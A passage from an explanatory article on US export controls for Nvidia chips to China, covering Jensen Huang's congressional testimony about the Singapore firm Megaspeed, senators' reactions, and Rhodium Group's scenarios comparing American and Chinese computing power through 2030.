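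Between the two hearings, Huang said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to China and that Megaspeed was not diverting chips there. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Has Not Sold Restricted Chips to China* (2026) describes this as an apparent contradiction of his House testimony, in which he couldn't give details of Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed or its checks on the company. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Huang could have consulted Nvidia's records in between, and a sale to a Singapore company isn't a sale to China even if Chinese customers end up using the chips. But if he still didn't know what checks Nvidia had made, he was in a poor position to give assurances about Megaspeed.

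House members also questioned Nvidia's general counsel, and lawmakers said this testimony differed from Huang's, according to a headline in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The two accounts could differ honestly if the witnesses knew different things about the same events. The general counsel's account is important because of the reported contact with BIS.

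In the Senate, Tim Scott said in his opening statement that the two parties were "of one mind" on this subject. If advanced chips were reaching China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut". He told Nvidia to preserve every document on the matter. In the transcript that Hendrix published, Scott gives smuggling, middlemen in third countries and remote access as examples, and doesn't attack the H200 licences. He also said the race with China was "not simply about market share", the measure Huang and Sacks prefer.

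Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, went further, saying that Huang had raised his company's profits for years by putting national security at risk and asking why the government had let him. She accused him of lying repeatedly to the public and investors to justify his sales to China. She also said she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the US. Huang doesn't want that either, so her remark is an objection to his case only if the Chinese military would use the chips.

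### Compliance and the case for exports

The scandal seriously weakens the case for selling chips to China under conditions. BIS relies heavily on what Nvidia tells it about buyers, and Nvidia has a financial reason not to investigate them closely. Its chief executive couldn't tell Congress what checks the company had made on a large customer in Singapore, where American officials can work much more freely than in China. If the government also delayed acting on its own suspicions, the conditions in the January rule may protect the US less than they appear to.

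It also damages Huang's credibility on facts that outsiders can't easily check, such as whether Chinese armed forces use Nvidia chips or whether smugglers get many of them. People who had taken his word for some of this because he runs Nvidia now have good reason to ask for records.

Huang's economic argument depends on other evidence, such as whether Chinese developers stay on CUDA and whether Huawei grows faster when Nvidia is absent. Those outcomes depend on programmers, factories and Beijing's policy, and would be the same if someone else ran Nvidia. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, has said he wants to know whether the relationship influenced Nvidia's "philosophy" on exports. Congress can reasonably ask, but Nvidia once earned more than a fifth of its revenue in China, so it didn't need outside influence to want to sell there.

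If Megaspeed were proven to have passed chips to China, Huang could argue that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips badly enough to break the law, and that controls don't keep the chips out of China. Amodei could argue that China has more American computing power than official figures show, so enforcing the rules properly would hold it back more than people expect. The proof would also make it harder to believe that Nvidia can sell to China safely under conditions it has to check itself.

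### Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group published its analysis on December 2, between Huang's two hearings. It estimates how much more computing power the US would have than Chinese companies under two policies, counting what those companies can use both in China and abroad.

In the first scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies keep renting American computing, but only through the big American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The results depend heavily on how well China expands its own chip production.

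| Policy | American advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group says that strict enforcement would raise the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. On Amodei's assumption about training costs, that would delay China by about six more months. By 2030, strict enforcement would add about eleven months of delay if Chinese production grew slowly and a little over four if it grew quickly. These conversions are rough, and copying from American models would shorten all of the delays.

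The table also shows how strong Huang's effect would have to be for strict enforcement to gain nothing by 2030. Strict controls would have to be the only reason China's production grew quickly rather than slowly. The US would then have five times as much computing as China in 2030 under either policy, though strict enforcement would have given it a much larger lead in 2027. If the controls explained only part of China's growth, strict enforcement would still leave the US further ahead in computing. Huang could reply that by 2030 a stronger Huawei would also be selling abroad, which a comparison of computing capacity doesn't measure.

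So the choice depends partly on when a lead would be most useful. Rhodium Group ties this to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human help. The gap in 2027 matters most if the first to achieve this gains a decisive lead, but the gap in 2030 matters more if the effects spread slowly.

The H200 licences may be the least important part of the decision. Beijing has let in so few of the chips that withdrawing the licences would take little computing away from China now, though it would prevent larger sales if Beijing changed its mind. Chinese companies probably get much more of their computing from rented and smuggled chips, and Rhodium Group says neither policy makes sense unless it deals with smuggling and unregulated renting.

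It expects Washington not to commit fully to either policy, probably because of fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House. If so, the US could leave the licences in force and enforce its other rules unevenly, while Beijing keeps building its own chip industry.
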